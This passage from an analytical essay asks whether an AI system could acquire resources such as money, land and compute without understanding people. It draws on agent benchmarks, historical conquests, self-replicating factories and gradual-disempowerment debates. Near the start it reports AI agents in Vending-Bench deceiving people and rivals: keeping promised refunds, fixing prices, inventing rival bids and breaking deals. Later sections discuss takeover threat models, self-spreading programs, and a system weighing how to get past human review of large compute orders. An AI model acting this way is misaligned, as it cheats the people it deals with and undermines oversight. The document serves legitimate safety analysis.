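The agents have clearly become better at deceiving others. Their instructions in Vending-Bench are to do whatever it takes to maximise their final balance, and some take this literally. TechRadar reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar but kept the money, and that it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Opus 5 invented competing bids to get better prices from suppliers. It also broke 11 agreements with rival agents, compared with two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude,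 break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and then sold below it.

Newer models are not always more deceptive. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception of this kind by that model, though it still joined price cartels. It also made less money than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published twelve days later, describes a partial return to the earlier behaviour.

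An invented rival bid works because the supplier expects to lose the sale, so using one takes at least level 4. The agents that did this well in Vending-Bench therefore used knowledge of people, so their success is not evidence that a system could succeed without it. The simulation probably also makes deception look more profitable than it is, because its suppliers are language models, while a real wholesaler could ask around, refuse the next order or call a lawyer.

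### A program with no idea of a customer

AutoVend tests five language models against a fairly ordinary stock-control program that never learned from human text. The program uses only what it can observe, such as past sales and delivery times, and it outperformed four of the five models.

| Manager of the 20 machines | Average final assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation over three runs | Shelf space in use |
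|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 89% |
| Rule-based program | 211 | 0 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 42% |

To decide how much to stock, the program compares the cost of running out with the cost of having too much. Let c be the profit lost when a customer finds an empty slot, and w the loss on an item that goes unsold. The best stock level, S, is the one at which

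probability that demand is at most S = c / (c + w)

If a bottle earns 2 yuan when sold and loses 0.50 when it isn't, the ratio is 2/(2 + 0.50), or 0.8, so the machine should hold enough to meet demand in four weeks out of five. If the program's records show that weekly demand averages 50 bottles with a standard deviation of 10, it fills the machine to about 58 bottles, and it doesn't need to know why people buy the drink to do this.

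The program sets prices by trial. Suppose a can costs it 10 yuan and sells ten times a day at 20, and that each 1% rise in price reduces sales by 1.5%. The daily profit is 92 yuan at a price of 18, 100 at 20, and 102 at 22, so the program learns that 22 is the best of the three prices. These trials count as level 4 by the standard that put Gjerstad and Dickhaut's trading program at a crude level 4, because the program learns how buyers respond to its own price. The stocking rule needs only level 2.

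This is some evidence against the incapacity claim at a small scale, but the setting suits the program very well. Shi and colleagues simulated customers with a formula fitted to six months of sales from 99 real machines, and these customers don't haggle or complain. They set the price responses themselves and did not check them against real sales. The suppliers are honest and charge fixed prices. The program's designers also built in their knowledge of retail, including a stocking rule that economists worked out in the 1950s.

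GPT-6.1 Sol, the one model that outperformed the program, probably did so partly by keeping its machines fuller. The simulated customers buy more from a well-filled machine, and each product is about 17% more attractive to them when the machine is 89% full than when it is 65% full. The model was no better than the program at judging customers' tastes or their sensitivity to price. Its choice of products scored slightly lower, and its prices were much further from the best ones.

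### The comparison these tests leave out

A direct test of the incapacity claim would train two systems of the same size and design, one with human text and one without, and give them the same money and the same task. The Diplomacy experiments came close to this in a board game. In the business tests, every language model learned from human text, and the one system that didn't was a hand-written program, so the gap in their results could come from other differences in design as well as from knowledge of people.

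The hardest part of designing the test would be the interface. A system without human text could not read a supplier's email, and it would lose for that reason alone. If researchers gave it order forms instead, the forms would supply some of the missing knowledge. The test would therefore need two versions. In the first, both systems would use forms, and any gap between them would mostly reflect levels 4 and 5. In the second, both would write and receive ordinary messages, and the restricted system could use whatever it learned about language along the way.

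Several other details would matter:

- The buyers and suppliers should include real people. Language models that learned from the same kind of text as one of the competitors might favour it, and a formula gives an agent hardly any reason to understand anyone.
- Both systems should trade through the same company, with the same accounts, so that standing doesn't affect the result.
- The sums should range from a single purchase at a posted price to orders large enough to move prices and provoke refusals.
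- Researchers should test what each system can predict about people before and after the trial. Filtering text about people out of the training data would probably leave some traces, and if the restricted system caught up only after its predictions improved, that would support the learning-first claim.

The test would also need many runs, because agents vary so much. Suppose each system's results have a standard deviation of c as a fraction of their average, and researchers want to detect a difference of d between the two averages. For the difference to be at least twice its standard error, each system needs about

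n = 8c² / d²

runs. For GPT-6.1 Sol in AutoVend, c was about 0.11, so three runs would be enough to detect a difference of 20%. For Kimi K3, c was 0.456, and the same difference would take 42. With real customers, 42 runs would mean opening 42 shops for each system, so researchers would probably have to start with simulations and use people only for the negotiations.

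## Obtaining resources without trading

Every case so far has required someone to agree to sell. A system could also take resources, or use ones nobody is guarding, which may require much less knowledge of people. The clearest examples are organisms that have taken over land, water and air without understanding those they displaced.

### Bacteria, weeds and rats

Cyanobacteria changed the whole planet without carrying any information about the microbes they competed with, which puts them at level 0. They use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. Water is far more common than the hydrogen sulphide and other substances that older light-using microbes needed, so cyanobacteria could spread to most places with light. The air held almost no oxygen until about 2.4 billion years ago, when the oxygen they released began to build up. Oxygen harms cells that have no defences against it,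 and many of the older microbes probably died out or survived only in places without oxygen, such as deep mud.

Cyanobacteria had time, which a system on Earth today might lack. Oxygen may have taken hundreds of millions of years to build up, because iron and volcanic gases kept absorbing it. The cyanobacteria also had no opponent that could trace the poisonous oxygen to its source and act against them.

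Instead of understanding, organisms have built-in knowledge, which comes from natural selection and fits only conditions that their ancestors met. For example, farmers weeding rice fields by hand for centuries pulled out the barnyard grass that looked different from rice, so the plants that looked most like rice survived, and some forms are now hard to tell from the crop until they flower. The weed carries information about how farmers choose what to pull, though no plant has a mental representation of a farmer. Looking like rice doesn't protect the weed from herbicides, so it had to evolve resistance to them separately.

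Invasive species show what built-in knowledge can do in a new place. *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023), written for the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, counts more than 37,000 species that human activity has established outside their natural range, about 3,500 of them with documented harm. It puts their worldwide cost at more than $423 billion in 2019 and finds that costs have quadrupled every decade since 1970, though some of that growth probably reflects better records. IPBES's *The role of businesses in the management and governance of biological invasions* describes the 2019 figure as probably a gross underestimate, and the evidence for it as "established but incomplete".

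The $423 billion figure measures what people lost, not what the organisms gained. An insect that ruins a harvest may eat only a small part of it. The figure is therefore good evidence that organisms with no model of people can do great damage, but weak evidence that they can gain control of many resources.

Most of these species also needed people to carry them. People introduced some on purpose, for expected benefits, and others by accident in cargo. Roy and colleagues name international trade as the most important economic driver. After arriving, a species depends on how well its inherited abilities happen to suit the new place. Some stay rare for a long time and then spread when a missing partner arrives, such as an animal that scatters their seeds. The count of 37,000 excludes species that arrived and died out, so it makes this way of gaining territory look more reliable than it is.

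People who try to remove an invasive species have an enormous technical advantage, but they still need to know how the animal behaves. A rat that feels ill soon after eating something unfamiliar will avoid it afterwards, so a fast poison leaves survivors that won't touch the bait. Modern baits take several days to work, which is too slow for rats to connect their illness with the bait. Conservation teams have used these baits to clear rats from hundreds of islands.

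### Programs that spread

Software can spread in a similar way. Since the 1980s, people have written programs that copy themselves between computers without the owners' permission, and criminals have used the infected computers to send spam or to generate digital currency using the owners' electricity. Some of these programs trick people into helping, so writing them required knowledge at level 4. Others exploit only software faults and contain no information about the owners.

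Access gained this way is hard to keep. In 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program that slowed down thousands of computers on the early internet. Administrators noticed the slowdown and were sharing fixes within a day or so. A program that uses only a little of each machine can stay hidden for longer but gains less computing power. Scattered home computers with slow connections are also a poor substitute for a data centre when running a large simulation whose parts constantly exchange results. The AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026 had learned from human text, so those incidents don't show what a system without knowledge of people could do.

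### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Conquest is the obvious case of people taking resources from others. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, compared it with a possible AI takeover in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, a 2020 essay for AI Impacts. The essay covers Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three took control of places whose populations far outnumbered their forces, and Kokotajlo argues that better technology and strategy made this possible. He warned that he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he added that reading some history books had not changed his overall view.

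Disease helped the conquerors in the Americas, and they didn't need to know anything about the societies it struck to benefit from it. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and within months killed the Mexica ruler Cuitláhuac, during the war with the Spaniards. In Peru, an epidemic may have killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro arrived, and the emperor's death led to a war between two of his sons. Kokotajlo expected, in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, that disease would prove to have mattered mainly because it reduced the number of native soldiers and set off the Inca war. The Spaniards didn't know what caused smallpox and could not have planned its effects. They benefited because many of them had survived it as children.

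But the small forces that took the capitals depended on knowledge of the people they were conquering. Cortés had two interpreters, Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned a Mayan language, and Malintzin, a woman given to the Spaniards by a defeated town, who spoke both that language and Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica. Through them Cortés learned that Tlaxcala, a state east of the capital, had been at war with the Mexica for decades. Tlaxcala fought him first and then joined him. At the siege of the capital in 1521, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of local allies. Pizarro also travelled with interpreters, and he invited the Inca ruler Atahualpa to a meeting and captured him there.

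Afonso's case separates the two influences because disease gave him no such help. According to Kokotajlo's essay, he usually had about a thousand soldiers and more support from home than the other two, and by 1513 he had completed his plan to seize the region's strategic ports. This slightly overstates his success, because his attack on Aden failed that year and left the Red Sea open to his rivals. His ships carried heavy guns that few opponents could match. Even so, a local sea captain called Timoji suggested the attack on Goa and brought men to it.

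The conquerors' letters and memoirs may exaggerate how well the Spaniards understood their opponents and understate how much they relied on others' knowledge. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire*, a student history paper, that these accounts present the campaign as a just war and make the native population look childlike. Writers with that aim had reasons to praise their own cunning and play down their allies.

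### Does a technical advantage replace knowledge?

These cases suggest a rule: the greater the technical advantage, the less the taker has to know about those who lose. A simple model of battle shows how it might work. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for combat, and in his version for hand-to-hand fighting, each fighter faces one opponent at a time. Suppose n attackers, each r times as effective as a defender, meet N defenders. The attackers win if

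r × n > N

If 500 attackers face 50,000 defenders, each attacker has to be worth more than 100 defenders (r > 100), and swords and horses don't give that large an advantage. If the attackers persuade 20,000 defenders to change sides, only 30,000 defenders remain. The condition is then 500r + 20,000 > 30,000, so r only has to exceed 20. A force with an r of 150 would not have needed allies, but Cortés did, and he got them by talking to people who disliked their rulers, which is level 5.

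So the rule holds in the model, but an ignorant attacker can't easily tell what its own r is. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into the interior of Florida in 1528 with much the same weapons as Cortés, and only four eventually got back to Spanish territory. Kokotajlo's three cases are all successes, and a fair test would have to include failed expeditions like this one.

The rule also covers only taking resources, not using them. The Spaniards wanted gold, food and labour, and in many places they left local nobles in charge of collecting tribute because they couldn't have run the system themselves. A taker that wants only empty land doesn't need to know about the inhabitants if its weapons are good enough, but one that wants a working power station also needs the people who operate it, deliver its fuel and make its spare parts, unless it can do all of that itself.

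### A factory that copies itself

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the proceedings of a 1980 NASA summer study, describes John von Neumann's idea for a machine that could build a copy of itself. The machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, throws it back if it isn't the one the tape calls for, and joins the right parts together until it has built a second machine. Then it copies its tape onto the new machine's blank tape and switches that machine on.

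Von Neumann's machine follows the instructions on its tape to build the body, then copies the tape without interpreting it. The tape therefore never has to describe itself. This answers an old objection that a machine with a complete description of itself would also need a description of that description, and so on without end. Neither step involves understanding anything, including people.

The weak point is that the sea supplies the parts ready-made. Freitas and Gilbreath mention a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. Copying is trivial in that case because someone else has done almost all the work. The important measure is therefore the share of its own parts and inputs that a system makes for itself, which engineers call closure.

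The NASA group tried to design a system with high closure for the Moon. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the result, a 100-tonne "seed" that would unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Some robots would melt lunar soil into slabs for the floor, and others would dig up soil for processing. One part of the factory would extract elements from the soil, another would turn them into components, and a third would assemble the components into machines, all under a roof of solar cells. The seed would take a year to set up and could then produce its own mass every year. Freitas and Zachary call the numbers crude estimates meant to show that the idea is possible in principle.

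They also give a faster growth rate for factories that work together. If N factories share the work on the next copy, it takes 1/N of a year, so going from N to 2N factories takes

1/N + 1/(N+1) + … + 1/(2N−1) ≈ ln 2 ≈ 0.69 years

for large N, or about eight months. On this basis, they calculate, output would reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years and more than four billion after eighteen, roughly the industrial output of the whole world at the time.

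### The missing four percent

Freitas and Zachary distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A lunar factory steered by operators on Earth could have complete closure of matter and energy but not of information. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space without self-copying had estimated that 90 to 96% closure was achievable. The remaining 4 to 10% would be light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Engineers call these "vitamin parts".

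It is difficult to get rid of the last few percent because each new machine brings parts of its own. Suppose the factory has n kinds of parts, and making each kind requires on average λ further kinds that it doesn't yet have. Those require more in turn, and the total is

n × (1 + λ + λ² + …) = n / (1 − λ)

as long as λ is below 1. With 1,000 kinds of parts, the total is 2,000 if λ is 0.5 and 10,000 if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Zachary point out that the world's industry as a whole clearly does make its own machines, so closure is possible at some size, but nobody knew the smallest size at which a machine economy could support itself. *Are self-replicating machines feasible?* stresses that full closure extends to every tool used to make every component, which makes standard parts essential.

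A hypothetical 100-tonne seed makes 96% of the mass it adds and imports the other 4%. After k doublings, it has a mass of 100 × 2ᵏ tonnes and has imported 4 × (2ᵏ − 1) tonnes. The land figures below assume that it covers about 113 square metres per tonne, as in the NASA design.

| Doublings | Total mass (tonnes) | Imported so far (tonnes) | Land covered (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.01 |
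| 5 | 3,200 | 124 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 4,092 | 12 |
| 15 | 3.3 million | 131,000 | 370 |
| 20 | 105 million | 4.2 million | 11,900 |

In the first few years, the imports would fit into a few lorries. Each imported tonne supports only 25 tonnes of factory, so a system could buy 4,000 tonnes in advance and not deal with a supplier again until it weighed 100,000 tonnes. Half of all the imports are needed during the last doubling in size. At an average of $100 a kilogram, the imports cost about $420 billion in total.

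For some parts, money would not be enough. If chips made up 1% of the imports by mass, the last doubling would need about 21,000 tonnes of silicon, while the world produces roughly 15,000 tonnes of silicon wafers a year. The system would face the same queues and reluctant suppliers that buyers of data centres already do. Imported parts also wear out, and if they last ten years, the finished factory would need about 420,000 tonnes of replacements a year just to stay the same size.

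96% closure reduces dependence on others by a factor of 25, which is less than five doublings. To stop depending on suppliers permanently, the system would need to make its own chips, and a chip factory is among the most complicated things people build.

### How fast a robot economy could grow

Recent estimates cover all of present-day industry, which can already make all its own equipment, and assume that machines do all the work. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought estimated that a dollar's worth of equipment would then take about a year to produce a dollar's worth of new output. If all of that output went into more equipment, the economy would double in roughly the same time.

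Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reached a similar result with more detailed data. The US government publishes tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, for example how much electricity, ore and machining goes into aluminium. From these, Binder calculated the fastest rate at which the whole set of industries could expand if it reinvested everything, a method that also goes back to von Neumann. If that rate is g per year and the economy reinvests a share s of its output, the doubling time is about

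T = ln 2 / (s × g)

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, a longer version of the analysis, g is about 0.8 when factories run nearly around the clock. The economy then doubles in ten months if it reinvests everything, or about 20 months if it reinvests half. If robots and computers are ten times as expensive and factories run today's hours, doubling takes just over two years. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and extra factories would have no workers.

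Binder doesn't expect such growth to begin immediately. He estimates that even with the necessary AI, electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) covers that early period. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. With unlimited money, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Even if robots got all of them, output would be capped at about 500,000 humanoids a year. The paper mostly leaves out the effect of robots building robots, so its figures describe the start of the process and don't contradict Binder's later growth rates.

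One objection to Davidson and Hadshar's estimate is that new mines take a long time to open. The reply is that the economy can still double quickly despite long delays. If a mine takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, it can start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the previous one, and mining uses only a small share of the world's equipment. This addresses construction time, but it assumes that there are enough known deposits and that their owners and the local authorities agree to the mining. Binder's estimate faced a similar objection about chips. He answered that semiconductors are only a small part of the capital required, though he had not examined that bottleneck in detail, and it may be hidden within a larger sector in the tables.

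The estimates also depend on inventions that don't exist yet. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that people have thought carefully about how capable AI systems might become but rarely about how hard particular technologies, such as self-copying probes, would be to develop. Binder assumes AI that can do any work people do, including negotiating and persuading, so his growth rates can't show that a system ignorant of human society would succeed.

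One of his points does bear on ignorance of human society. In his calculation, construction, machining and assembly determine the pace of growth, and he notes that it makes no difference whether AI can replace lawyers or babysitters. If people still had to do one task in twenty, those freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. The tasks left to people could include dealing with owners and officials, so a system with only technical knowledge might run most of a growing industry, as long as people were willing to handle the rest.

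### An inhabited planet

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2013) calculate that a self-expanding industry on the Moon, where it would have no neighbours, could start from as little as 12 tonnes of equipment landed over about 20 years. They give "free real estate" as one reason it could grow exponentially. Binder's tables also treat land as free in effect, because they include equipment and structures but not land.

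On Earth, nearly all land belongs to someone. The hypothetical seed factory would cover 12 square kilometres after ten doublings, like a large industrial park, and an area about the size of Qatar after ten more. Deserts and the seabed have fewer people nearby, but states claim almost every desert, and international bodies oversee mining on the deep seabed. A system could go to the Moon instead, but it would have to buy the rocket from people.

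One reader's comment on Binder's analysis compares the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet with some unimportant native animals. When the animals sit on something the factories need, the builder can trade products for it, trick them, push them out or kill them. Tricking people takes level 5, and only pushing them out or killing them could in principle work without understanding them. But on Earth, people control the chip factories, the power grid and the armed forces, so the builder would need an overwhelming technical advantage before it started, and it doesn't have one while it is small.

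Unlike the microbes poisoned by oxygen, people can also intervene early. Roy and colleagues conclude that prevention is the cheapest way to deal with invasive species, and that early detection and eradication also work in some settings. A self-copying factory would probably be easier to stop at 3,000 tonnes than at 3 million, and it would take ten years to grow from one to the other if it doubled every year. Even a system that knew nothing about people would have to deal with their interference, and might learn from it.

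It is less certain that people would stop it. Binder argues that regulation could slow automated industry but could hardly stop it everywhere, because the profits would be huge and a country that refused would fall behind one that didn't. In an interview for Forethought, *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he also argues that competition makes restraint unstable. But that argument assumes that some government wants the factories. In that case, people who expected to gain would supply the land and the missing parts, and the system would not have to take anything.

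## Resources that people bring to a system

Wheat covers more land than any other crop because people keep planting it. *How much grain is produced on a global scale?*, from the German growers' association UFOP, forecasts 220 million hectares of wheat, about nine times the area of the United Kingdom, and 210 million hectares of maize, the next largest crop. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) puts the harvested area of all the main crops at 1.5 billion hectares, about a seventh of which is wheat. Wheat's wild ancestors grew in parts of the Middle East, and farmers have since cleared forests and dug canals to grow it. A wheat plant represents nothing about farmers, so it belongs at level 0 on the scale.

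Wheat does fit farming very well, but the first farmers probably didn't plan that. Wild wheat drops its seeds when they ripen. A few plants hold on to them, and those seeds were more likely to go home with the harvesters and into the ground the next season. Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, quote Charles Darwin's term for this, "unconscious selection", in which people keep the plants they value without any thought of altering the breed. If a is the advantage that holding on to its seeds gives a plant at each harvest, then

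odds after t harvests = starting odds × (1 + a)ᵗ

where the odds are the ratio of plants that hold their seeds to plants that drop them. Suppose one plant in a thousand holds its seeds and the advantage is only 1%. After about 700 harvests, such plants make up half the field. According to *Human-Plant Coevolution*, the archaeological record suggests that the real change took thousands of years, so the average advantage may have been even smaller.

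Such a relationship can develop when neither side understands the other. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* describes longfin damselfish, which defend the patches of algae they feed on. Small shrimps shelter in these patches, and their waste fertilises the algae. Damselfish that host shrimps are in better condition than those that don't.

### Spending on data centres

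People also supply the growing computing power for AI, but over years instead of millennia. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures relayed by Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Most of the money went on chips and server sites. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion for the quarter and reports that the companies' own forecasts for the whole year total between $720 billion and $740 billion. Bank of America expects as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

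People and firms made these decisions, not the models that run in the data centres, though employees may well have used a model for tasks such as drafting spreadsheets. In October, for example, Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, while Meta raised the low end of its own forecast by the same amount.

The mechanism resembles the one that spread wheat. Useful output brings in revenue, the owner spends the revenue on more computers, and other users copy whichever system works best. Suppose two systems each start with $100 million of hardware, a fifth of which wears out every year. After running costs, the first earns 90 cents a year for each dollar of hardware and the second earns 60 cents. If the owners spend all of this on hardware, the first system's hardware grows by 70% a year and the second's by 40%. After five years they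 have about $1.4 billion and $540 million. Neither system needs to represent its customers, its rival or the future, because the owners' reinvestment takes the place of planning. In practice the gap could grow faster, since the owner of the second system might switch to a copy of the first.

Actual spending has outpaced this process. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in a year to $46 billion, according to Finance.ua, but the combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Five large technology companies also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, by LaC News24's count. Managers therefore have to persuade investors that the revenue will come, and they don't always succeed. After the October results, investors cut the technology companies' combined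 value by almost $900 billion.

### A protein predictor and its firm

Most of these data centres serve language models, which know a great deal about people, so the boom is little evidence of how much a system without that knowledge could attract. AlphaFold is a better example. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical building blocks. The only information about people in its training data is, at most, a trace of which proteins they thought worth studying.

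Other people supplied the social knowledge at every stage. Biologists had measured roughly 170,000 protein structures, often spending years on a single one. They had put the structures in a public archive, partly because journals required it. DeepMind's founders had persuaded Google to pay for long-term research. To convince biologists, DeepMind entered a contest to predict unpublished structures, and AlphaFold won by a wide margin in 2020. DeepMind then worked with a European public institute to release more than 200 million predicted structures in a free database, in formats that biologists already used. A sister company, Isomorphic Labs, sells the drug-discovery work. In January 2024 it announced agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth about $80 million up front and possibly billions more if the research succeeds.

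Choosing a test that sceptical biologists would accept took level 5 knowledge, and so did negotiating with drug companies. The combination of AlphaFold and its firm had this knowledge, though AlphaFold itself had none. A system that hires experts has to choose and check them, but AlphaFold doesn't have to judge anyone, because the people choose and check it. The firm's knowledge also changes when its customers change, unlike the fixed knowledge in a timer.

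Growing by being useful to people has a limit that wheat mostly avoids. AlphaFold's main training run used 128 of Google's processor cores for about eleven days, which is tiny compared with what a gigawatt data centre can provide. Once the 200 million predictions were in the database, biologists could look them up without running the program again. People need more wheat every year because they eat it, whereas they can keep reusing a correct prediction. A useful system therefore gains resources only as long as people want more of what it produces, and only as much as its owner chooses to provide.

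### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of growth could end badly even if no AI system seeks power. According to the paper, economies and states serve people reasonably well mainly because they need human work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have been about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and production no longer has to follow what workers want.

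Competition makes it hard for companies to keep people in charge of their decisions, because a company that does may lose to one that doesn't, and software is much easier to copy than a trained employee. The companies that gain can then use their money to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI operations outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

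Much of this would still work if the AI systems knew nothing about people. A technical system that designs better chips can raise the price of electricity for everyone else, as long as a firm bids for the power. But people would lose nearly all wages only if AI replaced nearly all work, including nursing, selling and negotiating. If AI systems had only technical knowledge, people would still earn money in those jobs. *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* makes a related point about the paper's one economic chart, which follows a scenario where machines eventually do every task. In another scenario from the same economists, new and more complex tasks keep appearing, and workers keep their share of income, at least at first.

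Past experience also gives some reason for doubt. Suppose equipment becomes 10% cheaper relative to wages. If firms respond by using 5% more equipment per worker, their spending on equipment falls by about 5% relative to wages (0.9 × 1.05 ≈ 0.95). If they use 20% more, it rises by 8%. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* reports that most estimates are closer to the first case. But those estimates come from machines that could do only some of a worker's tasks, so they may be a poor guide to machines that can do all of them.

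Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the industrial growth estimate in the previous section, objects in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that losing wages doesn't mean losing ownership. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and governments can tax it. Davidson expects a few people to become extremely powerful, which is a serious but different problem. In his view, scenarios in which everyone loses control depend on AI systems that don't do what people want. He adds that a gradual problem gives people time to respond.

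*Also very rough response*, a reply from the paper's side, argues that property depends on a state willing to enforce it, and that income can go to someone who has no say over it. Its example is Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name. Another commenter points out that English kings did not lose their power peacefully, since one was executed and another deposed. Davidson's point about ownership seems to be better evidence that somebody will stay in control than reassurance for people who own nothing. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, questions whether a peaceful loss of relative power has to be bad, since few people regret that industrialisation weakened the aristocracy.

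### When people stop supplying

Oats probably began as a weed in fields of other cereals. American farmers later grew them largely to feed horses, and in the early 1950s they harvested about 16 million hectares. They now harvest less than half a million, because tractors replaced the horses and soybeans paid better. The oat plant had no way to foresee the tractor or to make itself worth planting.

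AI systems can lose their resources much faster. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, about two years after releasing it, and could use the same processors to run newer models. A system with no human model might detect that it was getting fewer requests, which takes only level 2. It could not tell whether customers had found something cheaper, lost trust in it or run into a new law, and it could not persuade them to stay.

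The firm that owns a system can cut the price, improve the product or lobby against a law on the system's behalf, and it will usually try as long as the system is profitable. So the system's ignorance of society leaves it exposed mainly when the firm loses interest or when people outside the firm overcome its efforts. Governors in Texas and New York halted many data-centre projects in the summer of 2026, regardless of how much the developers knew about politics.

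Researchers disagree about how often this will happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaving out organised resistance, such as the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, or the screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in their 2023 strike. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI. Resistance also gets harder as people come to depend on a system. For example, abolishing wheat next year would cause a famine, and this dependence protects wheat far better than any knowledge about farmers could.

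### Is this acquisition?

One can argue that wheat has acquired its 220 million hectares. People gave it the land because of the plant's own characteristics, and the forests that grew there are gone regardless of who decided to clear them. Spengler and colleagues quote the archaeologist David Rindos, who wrote that one might equally well say "the plants chose humans to protect and disseminate them". Companies also get most of their money from customers who find them useful, and this still counts as acquiring it. For someone worried about how much land and electricity will be left for people, it matters little whether a system takes these resources or people give them to it.

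The argument against counting this as resource acquisition is that acquiring a resource means gaining control over it, and wheat cannot put its fields to any other use. A company can spend its customers' money on a new factory or a yacht, whereas AlphaFold cannot turn its processors to a different problem, and its owner can give them to another program at any time. This argument is more convincing, because resource acquisition worries people mainly when a system can use what it gains for its own goals. On that definition, systems that grow because people bring them resources don't refute the incapacity claim, but they show that it is less reassuring than it sounds, since a system that cannot acquire resources may still end up using a lot of them.

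A system would need less knowledge of society to acquire resources if people gave it a budget to spend as it chose. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", companies through which AI systems could hold assets, and considers the objection that they would hasten disempowerment. It notes that an A-corp's human owner would not be inclined to let the AI spend the company's assets on goals the owner didn't share. If an owner did allow it, the system would control resources without having had to understand anyone. To spend them on a large scale, though, it would have to deal with suppliers, officials and managers itself, or find another firm to do it.

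## Whether the system would learn about people on the way

A system that has to deal with suppliers and officials itself might learn how by doing it. In 2021 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued that a very capable science system with goals of its own may want more resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It might then learn about people quickly and act against them. Shah mostly accepted that a system somewhat smarter than humans would be safer if it were ignorant of people, but he worried about systems far smarter than that.

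The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The system has goals that reach beyond its assigned task.
- It can observe the world outside the task, or experiment on it.
- What it observes contains enough information about people.
- It learns fast enough to finish before anyone stops it.

The learning-first claim conflicts only with the assumption about speed.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists measure a reason to learn something by its value of information. This is the difference between what an agent can expect if it learns a fact before choosing and what it can expect if it has to choose without it:

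value of information = E[ max over a of u(a, θ) ] − max over a of E[ u(a, θ) ]

where a is an action, θ is the unknown fact, u(a, θ) is the payoff, and E is the average over everything θ might be.

Suppose processors would be worth $10,000 to a system's project. A provider's staff review large orders, and the system estimates that they approve half of them. If they refuse, they also close the account, so the system gets nothing. Small orders go through automatically but take longer, which reduces the processors' worth to $6,000. The system expects $5,000 from a large order and $6,000 from small ones, so it places small ones. If it could find out beforehand whether the staff would approve a large order, it would expect 0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 6,000 = $8,000, so knowing this is worth $2,000 to it.

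The system can do this calculation without any concept of staff. It only needs a record that large orders sometimes fail, which is level 2 on the scale. But the calculation gives it a reason to learn how people will respond, which is level 4.

The answer's value grows with the size of the purchase. If every sum in the example were a thousand times larger, the answer would be worth $2 million. It would be worth nothing if another provider would accept the same order a second later, or if the system had no use for processors beyond the ones its developers supply. A protein predictor therefore gains nothing from studying biologists. Shah worried that systems might have wider goals but did not assume they would. An owner can also give a system a wider goal by telling it to get as much computing power as it can.

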